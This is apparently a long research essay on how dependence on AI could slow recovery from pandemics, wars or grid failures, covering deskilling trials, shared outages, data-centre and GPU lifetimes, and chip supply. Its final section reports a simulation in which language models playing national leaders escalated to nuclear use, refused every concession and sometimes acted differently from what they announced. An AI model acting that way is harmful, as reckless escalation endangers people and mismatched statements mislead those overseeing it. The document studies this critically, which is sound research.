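Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarizes the study as finding that automation had left manual skills largely intact but had weakened pilots' ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. Losing those abilities may be a larger problem than losing manual skills. Survivors of a catastrophe would need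 them because much of their equipment would be damaged in ways that no checklist covers.

These doctors and pilots had once learned their jobs properly, but people who learn with AI from the start may never do so. Several randomised trials test this by giving some participants AI while they practise and then taking it away. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews many of them, including one by Bastani and colleagues with high-school mathematics students and one by Barcaui with undergraduates. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave adults fraction problems. Shen and Tamkin (2026) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had software engineers, most of them junior, learn an unfamiliar programming library. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor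 and Reyes (2026) got the opposite result from most of the others.

| Trial | Participants | Result without AI, compared with people who never had it |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | About 1,000 students in the whole trial | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, chatbot that gives hints | Same trial | No detectable difference |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 585 adults | Solved 71% of problems, against 77% |
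| Shen and Tamkin | 52 engineers | Scored 50% on a quiz, against 67% |
| Barcaui | 120 undergraduates | 11 percentage points lower after 45 days |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 people | 0.27 standard deviations higher |

How people use AI seems to greatly affect how well they later work without it. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61% of those with AI mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems on their own. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. Participants chose how to use it, so the ones who asked for answers may have been less interested in fractions, although all the groups did about equally well on a test beforehand. Anthropic found a similar pattern among its engineers, but in groups of only two to seven people. The engineers with AI fell furthest behind on debugging (finding out why code doesn't work).

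These trials were all far too short to measure the effects of a lifetime of AI use. Liu and colleagues gave people AI for 10–15 minutes and didn't pay them for correct answers, so the result may partly reflect impatience. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz minutes after the task. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, by contrast, people with AI broke the test rules more often, which may have inflated their scores. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) also reports that Karny and colleagues (2024) detected no loss of skill after AI assistance.

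*Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) describes a trial by Sankaranarayanan (2026) in which people with unrestricted AI wrote software as productively as people whose AI gave more structured help. When both groups later had to maintain software without AI, 77% of those who had used unrestricted AI failed, compared with 39% of those who had received structured help.

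Data from schools also suggest, though less conclusively, that relying on AI weakens people's skills. FutureEd, an education think tank, describes a study in which students' success on word problems in supervised mathematics tests fell from about 80% to about 60% after ChatGPT's release. Their success on graphing problems, which were harder to hand to a chatbot, did not fall, so a general decline after the pandemic is a less likely explanation. But other things could have changed too.

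People made similar predictions about earlier technologies and were mostly wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) think that specific skills may decay with AI use, but that basic cognitive abilities are much harder to change, partly because even deliberate brain training barely improves them. If they are right, survivors could still learn the skills they lacked. Fan concludes that no finding so far supports a claim about the whole population in either direction.

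Recovery depends partly on whether people's skills have faded or never formed, because a faded skill leaves something to build on. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, which did not study AI, found that beginners kept 60–76% of their improvement after a year. Someone who never learned needs a teacher, and teachers may be scarce after a collapse. Fan, writing about displaced workers, describes education as the main way societies have recovered from technological change, because the next generation learned what the new economy needed. Survivors of a collapse would rely on education even more.

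Recovery also depends on how many people still have a skill. Rodriguez expects vital occupations to start vanishing when a catastrophe kills somewhere between 99% and 99.99% of people. Suppose AI dependence cut the number of people who could do some vital job unaided to 1% of today's number. A catastrophe that killed 99% of people would then leave as few who could do the job as one that killed 99.99% would today. Halving the number would have a much smaller effect, making a 99% catastrophe like a 99.5% one today.

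In the studies above, people did a task somewhat worse, which is far less severe than a hundredfold drop in the number of people who can do it. A drop that large would probably take a generation, as people who learned the work without AI retired and few replaced them.

### Giving up the manual fallback

Staff and equipment for manual work cost money every year and are useful only when the automation fails. In a hypothetical fertiliser plant that an AI has run without trouble for ten years, the manager doesn't replace the operators who retire. Nobody updates the written procedures when the machinery changes, because nobody reads them. At the next refit, the company buys cheaper valves without handwheels.

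During a short outage, the plant would shut down until the outage ended. Survivors trying to restart it after a collapse would have a harder job. Even with a generator and raw materials, they would have to work out how the process runs. They could train people to replace the lost operators, but they would also have to build manual controls because the plant no longer has handwheels.

The closest thing to a field test of this mechanism is a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, a researcher in Helsinki, of accountants who had used an automated accounting system, though not an AI one, for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* They had forgotten these tasks even though they had done the same job throughout, and they lost the system in a country where everything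 else still worked.

Organisations may also stop hiring beginners if AI can do the simple tasks beginners usually do. Much skilled work depends on tacit knowledge, which juniors pick up by doing those tasks next to someone experienced. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, warns that firms hiring no junior developers now will have no senior ones in five to ten years. It also reports that computer-science enrolment at four-year US colleges fell 8.1% in the 2025–26 academic year, the steepest fall of any field.

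Junior developers have fared badly, which could be the start of a shortage of people who understand software, but the link to AI is uncertain. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that higher interest rates, changes to the tax code and excessive hiring after 2021 could also explain the trend. It cites a Danish study of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, which found that AI chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours in 11 exposed occupations after two years.

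Knowledge can also disappear outside firms. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) lists the erosion of local and Indigenous knowledge among AI's possible harms. Its case studies, including one on agriculture, rest on two interviews each and illustrate possible harms rather than measure them. A farmer who follows an app's advice on when to plant may stop teaching their children to judge the soil. Such a loss would matter for recovery because subsistence farmers are among the people most likely to survive a collapse.

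### Failing at the same time

If one hospital loses its AI, other hospitals can take its patients and send technicians. They can't do this if they rely on the same AI and lose it too. Two recent outages, neither caused by AI, show how a shared system can fail for many users at once.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had crashed by then. This was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many were in airlines, hospitals and banks. Machines that kept crashing often couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to restart many by hand and delete the faulty file. Hospitals postponed operations and used paper, and some airport staff handwrote boarding passes. Most machines were working again within about a week, though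 Delta Air Lines cancelled around 7,000 flights over five days.

The second outage affected AI services directly. On 18 November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, cut off many users of both ChatGPT and Claude. A database change had doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare's software uses to detect bots, and the software crashed when it read the file. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and service was fully restored after nearly six. ChatGPT and Claude run on different models from different companies, but a customer who paid for both as insurance could still have lost both. Many of Cloudflare's customers also couldn't log in to its control panel to route their traffic around the fault.

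These cases are rather reassuring evidence about recovery from a collapse, because people improvised and engineers fixed the cause within hours. But they still had working power, telephones and offices, and they knew exactly what a repaired system should look like.

A catastrophe could remove those advantages. First, every organisation that lost the shared service would need the same few specialists at once. CrowdStrike's customers could repair their own machines by following simple instructions, but few organisations could rebuild an AI model or a data centre. Second, the repairs might themselves require AI. If engineers relied on an AI system to diagnose faults in the network, and that system needed the network to run, they could not restore either until the other was working. This rarely happens in ordinary outages because another copy of the failed system is still running elsewhere.

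Shared AI could also hinder recovery while it is still running. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that organisations relying on similar systems may make correlated decisions. After a disaster, conditions would differ from those in the systems' training data, so the systems could all make the same mistake, and people might not catch it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a mammography experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when they were given wrong suggestions they believed came from an AI. Experience reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

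### Using up the spare capacity

Firms keep extra stock because they can't predict demand exactly. A textbook formula for how much they need is:

*safety stock = z × σ × √L*

Here σ is the typical error in a forecast of one day's demand, *L* is the number of days a delivery takes, and *z* depends on how often the firm is willing to run out. The formula assumes that errors on different days are independent.

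A hypothetical pharmacy sells about 100 doses of a drug a day, with a typical daily forecasting error of 30 doses and a delivery time of nine days. If it sets *z* at 2, it accepts a roughly 2% chance of running out before each delivery and needs 2 × 30 × √9 = 180 extra doses. If AI halves the forecasting error, the pharmacy can cut its extra stock to 90 doses without raising that chance. In ordinary times this has only benefits, because the pharmacy ties up less money in stock and fewer drugs expire.

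But the formula assumes the delivery will come. If a war closes the factory, the extra stock now covers less than one day of sales instead of almost two. A day makes little difference to one pharmacy, but smaller stocks of food, fuel, medicine and spare parts across a whole country would shorten the survivors' grace period and leave them fewer spare pumps and bearings to restart anything with.

Even with AI, the pharmacy could still choose to raise *z* or spend the savings on an emergency reserve. Whether it would depends on regulation and competition, since a pharmacy that paid for a large reserve would have to charge more than nearby competitors.

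In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, David Manheim (2020) makes a more general argument of this kind. He starts from Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that at some level of technology civilization will almost certainly be devastated by default, for instance because anyone could make a weapon of mass destruction. Manheim suggests that devastation might not require a dangerous invention, because advancing technology could make the systems that keep people alive so complex and fragile that they would inevitably collapse at some point unless people deliberately prevented it.

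The argument is roughly that complex, tightly connected systems are usually more productive, so the firms and countries that adopt them tend to outcompete those that don't. The weaknesses of these systems are hard to see because nobody can test how a whole economy responds to an extreme shock. Those who profit from cutting a reserve also suffer only a small part of the harm if everything collapses. Each decision therefore makes sense to the person who makes it, but the system grows more fragile until a shock arrives that it can't absorb.

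AI plausibly speeds up several of these steps. It makes complex systems easier to run, finds slack that human managers had missed and lets people operate things they don't understand. But the hypothesis holds only if fragility grows faster than people repair it, and in some industries it clearly hasn't. In aviation, where people learned from accidents one at a time, newer generations of airliners have much lower fatal accident rates than older ones, even though their pilots rely more on automation.

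Nobody can learn from repeated global collapses, but smaller failures can help people prepare. After the CrowdStrike outage, a hospital that had struggled with paper forms had a good reason to practise with them. AI that failed every few months would give many organisations a similar reason to practise working without it. Recovery may therefore be hardest if AI works almost perfectly for thirty years and then fails. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a version of this problem as one of the "ironies of automation", because people are left with the hardest tasks, which the machine can't do, while losing the practice those tasks require.

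### Would losing AI cause a second catastrophe?

Besides slowing recovery, dependence on a technology could lead to a second disaster if the first one causes the technology to be lost. *Double catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) describes how this could happen with stratospheric geoengineering, in which aircraft or other equipment spread reflective particles high in the atmosphere to cool the Earth. The particles fall out within a few years, so someone has to keep replacing them. Meanwhile, greenhouse gases may continue to build up, and the particles hide the warming those gases would otherwise cause.

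If a pandemic or nuclear war made society collapse, nobody could keep up the injections, and temperatures would rise quickly to where they would have been without geoengineering. Survivors already struggling to grow food would then face a rapidly changing climate. Baum and colleagues think the worst plausible outcomes include human extinction. They don't conclude that geoengineering is always a mistake, because unchecked climate change might also cause a global catastrophe, and the choice depends on which catastrophe is more likely.

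AI services share part of this structure. They need constant upkeep, which a collapse could easily end (the next section covers how long their hardware and power might last). While they run, the gap between what people do with AI and what they could do without it may widen unnoticed every year, and people face the whole gap at once when the AI stops.

The comparison fails after that. Warming affects everyone, whatever they do, and continues for as long as the gases stay in the air, whereas a lack of skill starts to shrink as soon as people practise. Survivors could also do without many of the things AI does, such as targeted advertising, and few would seek a screening colonoscopy. Losing AI would be a serious second shock only where survivors still needed a service it had provided, couldn't replace that service before people died, and still had the other things it required, such as electricity.

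The analogy with geoengineering is closer when AI holds back a danger that keeps growing. Suppose that AI blocked most attacks on the computers that run water systems, and that attackers had meanwhile built much better tools. If the defence failed and the attackers' tools kept working, the water systems would be less safe than if nobody had ever used AI. This could happen, but only if a catastrophe stopped the defenders and not the attackers, who also need computers and electricity. Greenhouse gases need neither, so they would still warm the planet if a catastrophe stopped geoengineering.

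### What AI adds to older kinds of dependence

Rich societies already can't manage for long without electricity and software. If a collapse cuts off the power, a city's pumps stop whether an AI or a person was controlling them. Moersdorf and colleagues estimated the harvests that would be lost without electrical infrastructure, and their estimate doesn't involve AI. On this view, AI is one more thing that stops working when nearly everything else has, and depending on it would hardly change the odds of recovery.

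This reply is strong for the first few months after a collapse but weaker later on. Once survivors have a generator and a working pump, they may still lack someone who understands the treatment plant, and deskilling would then begin to matter. AI may also take over more of that understanding than earlier machines did. Fan argues that previous technologies automated simpler mental work and schools responded by teaching harder work. Students now delegate the harder work too. In 574,740 student conversations with Anthropic's AI, the two most commonly delegated kinds of thinking were creating (39.8%) and analysing (30.2%).

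Most workplaces probably still depend only modestly on AI in late 2026. In Gallup's November 2026 survey, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, 53% of US employees said they use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% said they use it every day. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's December 2026 article *Goldman crunches the layoff math*.

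Those numbers measure use, which is a poor guide to dependence. Someone who has a chatbot tidy up their emails every morning could easily stop. A hospital could depend heavily on AI inside a supplier's product without any employee mentioning it in a survey. A better measure would be how much essential work an organisation could still do after a month without AI, which the surveys don't cover.

AI use is also uneven across industries. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, according to the same Census figures. Computing firms write and repair software for everyone else. If their engineers gradually lost the ability to debug it themselves, as the Anthropic and Sankaranarayanan trials give some reason to fear, everyone who depends on software would also depend on AI. A town whose water plant uses no AI could have electricity and undamaged computers but still be unable to run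 the plant, because nobody could fix its control software without AI.

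## How long would AI systems keep running after a catastrophe?

Most AI services run in data centres. A chatbot app on a phone usually just sends questions to a data centre, so if the data centre stopped, the service would stop even in places the catastrophe had spared. A data centre that lost grid power would run for hours or days on stored fuel. One that kept its power but lost its technicians and spare parts might run for weeks or years, and a lack of new chips would take years to matter.

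### Power, cooling and connections

Most data centres switch to diesel generators when they lose grid power. The standards described in the Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026) require certified sites to store enough fuel for at least 12 hours, and many store enough for 48 or 72. Diesel keeps for about two years, or indefinitely if staff regularly clean and test it, so operators are more likely to run out of fuel than to have it go bad.

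Data centres would need deliveries once their stored fuel ran out. A generator gets roughly 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity from a litre of diesel, so a 100-megawatt data centre would burn about 600,000 litres a day, enough to fill 20 tanker lorries. Hospitals and water pumps would need the same fuel. Operators could make their stock last longer by switching off most of the servers. At a tenth of the normal load, 72 hours of fuel would last up to a month.

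Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and without cooling they often have to shut down within minutes. *Rethinking the Cost of Energy Resilience for Critical Facilities* (2026), by the engineering firm Thornton Tomasetti, lists several failures that can follow a power cut, including cooling systems that overheat, suppliers who can't deliver fuel, and staff who can't reach the site.

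The network inside a data centre is less of a worry. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of the switches connecting Alibaba's servers crash or have a critical error each month. Even if all those faults were permanent, half of the switches would still work after a century. But the cables and phone masts between a data centre and its users also need electricity, so a town could lose access to a data centre that has its own power station.

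### Running without technicians

If the power stays on, a data centre can run for a while with few people. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. Unexpected faults interrupted the training 419 times in 54 days, but software handled all but three of these interruptions without significant manual work by staff.

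Such software often removes a faulty server from the job without repairing it. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) examines fault records from a ByteDance cluster with more than 1,000 GPUs. It classes 46% of the faults as software, 41% as hardware and 13% as problems with the building or its environment. Engineers could fix many of the software faults from home. For most of the others, someone would have to go to the site, often with a spare part.

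People would probably lose the ability to train new models well before they lost the existing ones. Training usually requires every GPU to work at the same time. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) estimates that a cluster of that size has a failure every 18 minutes and takes up to 10 minutes to restart, which leaves 44% of the time for training. Restarting only the group of GPUs that contained the fault raised this to 80%. A finished model can run on much smaller groups, so one broken server stops only a small part of the service.

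A damaged grid might also struggle to supply a training cluster. When Meta's GPUs all paused or started together, the data centre's power demand could change instantly by tens of megawatts.

### Attacks on data centres

A war could destroy data centres directly. In early March 2026, near the start of the Iran war, Iranian drones hit several Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and that water from firefighting did further damage. On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not restore customer data stored only in one of its three UAE zones. Its Bahrain region was also effectively offline. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that Amazon gave no date for recovery and that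 the UAE was considering underground data centres.

The war may have slowed the repairs, but Amazon had committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, and its suppliers elsewhere were still working. Most customers resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. Like the people of Hiroshima, they could rely on places that the attack hadn't touched. After a worldwide war, there might be few such places, and a badly damaged data centre might never reopen.

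Attackers could destroy much of the world's AI capacity by hitting relatively few sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026), a public database built from satellite images and permits, covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of global GPU cluster performance and China had 15%. A war between the two countries could therefore disable most of the world's capacity.

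Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Survivors who found an intact data centre might be unable to use it without its owner's passwords and encryption keys.

### Where new chips come from

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Its share of the contract chipmaking market reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Only Samsung and Intel can compete with it in the most advanced chips, according to Yole Group's *Status of the Semiconductor Foundry Industry 2026* (2026).

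AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips placed close to the processor. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* puts SK hynix's share of revenue from this memory at about 50% in the second quarter, Samsung's at about 33% and Micron's at about 18%. The same three companies earned about 88% of third-quarter revenue from DRAM, the working memory in nearly all computers, according to a market report covered in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese news article. DRAM revenue was almost five times as high as a year earlier, but shipments had grown by only about 4%. According to the report, the main new factories are expected to start production only in 2028, so even very high prices can't increase the supply quickly.

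A war over Taiwan could stop most production of AI chips without damaging data centres elsewhere. A blockade might be enough, because the factories need to import materials and export their chips. Existing AI services would keep running on fairly new hardware. Stanford HAI estimates that global AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and at that rate about 70% of that capacity is less than a year old. But growth would largely stop, and operators would have to save their spare chips for repairs.

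How soon other companies could replace TSMC is uncertain. Intel and Samsung both began selling chips made with the newest "2-nanometre" processes in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). They may have the skill to replace TSMC, but they lack the capacity. *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* (van Gerven) reports an older forecast that Taiwan's share of capacity for advanced chips would still be 60% in 2027, down from 68%. TSMC is building factories abroad, but Haver Analytics points out that its most advanced research and know-how remain in Taiwan. Chip designers would also have to adapt their designs to another company's process. The shortage would probably last for years, and it would be worse if the war reached South Korea, the home of Samsung and SK hynix.

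### How quickly the chips would wear out

After a wider collapse, survivors would have only the chips that already existed. Published failure rates give a rough idea of how long those would last. During the Llama 3 training, faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions and faults in the GPUs' memory caused another 72. If each of these 220 faults had permanently destroyed one of the 16,384 GPUs, the yearly failure rate would be:

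*220 / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 9.1%*

At a constant rate and without replacements, the time until half of the GPUs have failed is:

*ln 2 / 0.091 ≈ 7.6 years*

Newer data give very different failure rates. Salpekar and colleagues had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day while training on about 32,000 GPUs, and faulty GPUs and GPU memory caused 30% of them. Assuming the usual eight GPUs per server, that is about 3.2% of GPUs a year. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DumpsterCluster*, built a cluster from 128 second-hand GPUs of a model first sold in 2017 and had to replace eight parts in a year. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience that 2–5% of the hardware in its AI clusters failed each month and that many of the failures needed repair by the supplier.

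| Source of the rate | What it counts | Failure rate | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | GPUs and their memory | 9.1% a year | 7.6 years |
| Salpekar and colleagues | GPUs and their memory | 3.2% a year | 22 years |
| Cao and colleagues | All replaced parts, per GPU | 6.25% a year | 11 years |
| IBM, cited in *ReviveMoE* | All hardware failures | 2–5% a month | 1.2–2.9 years |

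The 22-year figure may be too optimistic for survivors, because Meta's engineers had fixed particular faults and quickly removed GPUs that malfunctioned. The IBM figures are probably too pessimistic, since they treat every repairable failure as permanent. Data from older machines suggest that many GPUs last a long time. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses the Titan supercomputer, which ran from 2012 to 2019. Only about 22% of its 19,319 GPUs had a recorded failure. According to the blogger Sean Goedecke, Google says it has eight-year-old AI chips still working at full load.

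All of these estimates leave out a lot. Many faults aren't permanent, and a reset fixed 50 of the 58 incidents in Cao and colleagues' cluster. But the calculation assumes that GPUs don't fail faster as they age, and it uses failure rates from data centres with good cooling, steady power and clean air. Failure rates can also change over time, and *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) cites a cluster of 16,000 GPUs in which they varied sevenfold.

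The calculation also treats GPUs as if each worked alone. Only one of the eight parts that Cao and colleagues replaced was a GPU. Five were central processors, each in a server with eight GPUs. Without spares, those five failures could have disabled as many as five of the 16 servers within a year. Survivors could limit such losses by repairing some servers with parts from others. They would probably also have far more GPUs than they could power, so they could keep most in storage.

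Even at a failure rate of 9.1% a year, about 7% of GPUs would still work after 30 years. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a common Nvidia GPU. If the catastrophe itself destroyed none of them, survivors would still have the equivalent of more than a million H100s after 30 years. They would probably run out of electricity and people who can repair servers much sooner than chips.

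### Models on laptops and phones

Some AI doesn't need a data centre. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, without an internet connection. The memory this takes depends mostly on the number of parameters, which are the numerical values a model learns during training:

*memory in gigabytes ≈ billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8*

People often compress models to 4 bits per parameter, with some loss of quality. A model with 8 billion parameters then needs about 4 gigabytes of memory, plus some working space, so it can run on many recent phones. One with 32 billion needs about 16 gigabytes, plus working space, so it requires a good laptop.

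Models of that size are already quite capable. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, did about as well on several benchmarks as Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many parameters and was one of the strongest models in the world in mid-2025. The best data-centre models of late 2026 are far stronger, but small models have probably improved as well. Still, similar scores on a few benchmarks don't make two models equally useful. A small model has less room to store facts, which could matter a lot to someone asking about a drug dose (a later section covers what survivors could learn from such models).

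A single solar panel could power a laptop running an AI model. The laptop might draw 60 watts. A 100-watt panel that gets the equivalent of four hours of full sun a day produces 400 watt-hours. Perhaps 300 would be left after losses, enough to run the laptop for five hours a day. If soot from a nuclear war blocked three-quarters of the sunlight, the laptop could still run for more than an hour a day. A phone draws much less power and could run for longer.

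There is little evidence on how long such devices would last in these conditions. Solar panels usually work for decades. A laptop's battery would probably wear out within several years, but many laptops can run without one while the sun is shining. Heat, damp and dust would shorten the life of everything else. Survivors' main advantage would be having so many devices. To take an illustrative figure, if 15% of laptops failed each year, about 20 out of every 100 would still work after ten years, and people could copy the model from one to another.

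A town with a better power supply could run a larger model. Cao and colleagues ran a model with 70 billion parameters on 16 of their old GPUs, which cost $960 in total, at 189 tokens (pieces of words) per second. But those GPUs alone can draw almost 5 kilowatts, and the team had to write its own software to run the model well on them.

### Which AI would last longest?

In most collapses, the most capable AI systems would probably fail first. They need a large, steady supply of electricity, a working network and skilled staff, and they run in relatively few places. Small models on laptops and phones would probably last longest, because they need very little power and no single failure could stop them all. But they would help only people who had downloaded one beforehand or could find someone who had.

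A pandemic could reverse the order, leaving data centres useful for longer than phones. In Rodriguez's Case 1, half of humanity dies but the machines are undamaged. If enough people kept the power stations running, data centres could go on serving the smaller population, and their software would handle many of the faults. A dead person's phone is useless to anyone who doesn't know the passcode, and few phones have a model stored on them. The outcome would depend largely on whether frightened workers stayed at home, and commenters on Rodriguez's post disagreed about whether they would. It would depend less on workers if AI systems could already maintain their own machines, a possibility discussed in the section on AI and the survivors.

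A war over Taiwan that didn't spread would also favour data centres, since large cloud companies could outbid people who wanted new phones and laptops. Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere might do the same, though this is less certain. The electromagnetic pulse could damage unprotected electronics over a very wide area, so a shielded data centre with its own power supply might outlast many of the laptops around it.

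## How could a pandemic, a war or a grid failure become permanent?

Losing skills, spare parts or data centres makes recovery harder, but none of these losses is permanent by itself. A disaster becomes existential only if a series of barriers fails, such as emergency stocks, repair crews and the survivors' ability to start again. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend checking each step in such a scenario separately, because evidence that one step could happen doesn't show that the next one would. A scenario can be unlikely even if every step sounds plausible. If there are five steps, and each has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all five happen is about 3%.

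### A pandemic

A pandemic leaves machines intact, so it threatens essential services mainly by keeping away the people who run them.

| Step | What normally stops it | How AI could change this | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very deadly disease spreads worldwide | Early detection, isolation, vaccines | Faster detection and drug design, but also help for people who want to make pathogens | Pandemics observed, but none that killed half of humanity |
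| Food, medicine and power fail because too few workers turn up | Spare staff, stocks, protection for key workers | Services need fewer workers, but fewer people can stand in | Staff shortages observed, worldwide failure only argued |
| People can't tell which instructions to trust | Familiar doctors, officials and news sources | Advice in any language, but also convincing fakes | Distrust observed, a decisive role for AI only argued |
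| Survivors never restore the services | Undamaged machines, manuals, skilled survivors | Deskilling, but also AI that teaches | Only argued |

How much AI helps someone make a pathogen is hard to measure. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that studies should compare people who use AI with similar people who use ordinary sources of information, and that better answers to written questions don't prove someone would succeed in a laboratory.

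The COVID-19 pandemic is a weak test of the second step because it killed well under 1% of humanity and most sick workers were back within weeks. Hospitals ran short of staff and many goods arrived late, but electricity and water kept flowing in most places. A disease that killed a third of the people it infected would also frighten many healthy workers into staying at home.

AI could make a service either more or less vulnerable to such absences. Suppose a water plant has 12 trained operators and needs four of them to keep going. If each has a 40% chance of being ill or too afraid to come in, and these chances are independent, the chance that too few turn up is 1.5%. AI then takes over most of the work, so one operator is enough, and the company cuts the team to three. The plant still has three times as many operators as it needs, but the chance that nobody comes in is 0.4³, or 6.4%. Both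 figures would probably be higher because colleagues infect each other.

Software can only adjust the dose of chlorine. Someone still has to deliver the chlorine, clear a blocked screen and replace a worn pump, so the AI could not run the plant for two months with nobody there. If it could, the plant would be safer than it was before automation. The plant also relies on chemical factories, lorry drivers and power stations with staffing problems of their own, so it could stop even if all its own operators were healthy.

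Distrust could make these shortages worse. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a society may keep its equipment and experts but lose the ability to bring them together where they are needed. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, imagines a world in which fake messages convincingly imitate people's friends, colleagues and public officials. In a pandemic, for example, nurses might get a call in their manager's voice saying that the hospital had closed. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that the danger depends on whether fakes change how people respond, rather than on how many there are. A fake call does little harm if the nurses live nearby and can see that the hospital is open.

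The last step has the least support. Epidemics end, usually because most survivors are immune or because people meet too rarely to pass the disease on. The survivors would still have undamaged power stations and factories, with more of both per person than before. Some machines would rust or flood untended, and deskilling could add years or decades to the work of restarting the rest. But the loss would be permanent only if their descendants also failed for centuries to work out how the machines operate, with examples all around them. A disease that kept returning would make this more plausible, though it would need to stay deadly in a sparse population with growing immunity.

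### A war

A nuclear war would destroy much of the equipment that a pandemic would spare, and it could happen again while people were rebuilding.

| Step | What normally stops it | How AI could change this | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crisis turns into nuclear war | Leaders' fear of nuclear war, time to check warnings | Better analysis, but less time to decide and perhaps aggressive advice | AI behaviour simulated; no nuclear war between nuclear powers observed |
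| The war wrecks computing and trade worldwide | Undamaged regions, stocks, other suppliers | More work depends on a few data centres and chip factories | Local damage observed, worldwide loss only argued |
| Fighting starts again during rebuilding | Exhaustion, used-up weapons, negotiation | Faster or mistaken decisions, but also help with checking a ceasefire | Renewed wars observed, AI's role only argued |
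| Survivors never rebuild | Undamaged regions, salvage, surviving knowledge | Loss of AI that people had come to depend on | Only argued |

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised, in varying terms, to leave any decision about using nuclear weapons to people. AI could still influence those decisions by summarising intelligence or drawing up the options that leaders choose from. It might catch a false alarm that a tired officer would miss, but it might also leave leaders less time to check a warning if each side feared that the other's automated systems would act first.

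In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, to represent an accident or an unauthorised attack, and only that model was told that the action was unintended.

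The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a limited area, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack on the other's homeland. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents turned smaller escalations by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side threatened or launched a nuclear strike, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

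Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more aggressive. Without one, it was usually restrained and lost all four of its games against other models. With one, it crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use every time and won six of eight games. A model that looks cautious in one test could therefore be dangerous in another. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, and Payne acknowledges he can't fully separate the two effects.

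There are good reasons to doubt that these games predict what AI would do in a real crisis. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. The models were playing characters, one of them described in the instructions as unpredictable, and at least one scenario included the line "this opportunity may not come again". A model that acted recklessly may just have been playing its part. The games also had winners, which could encourage a model to treat nuclear weapons as a way to win.

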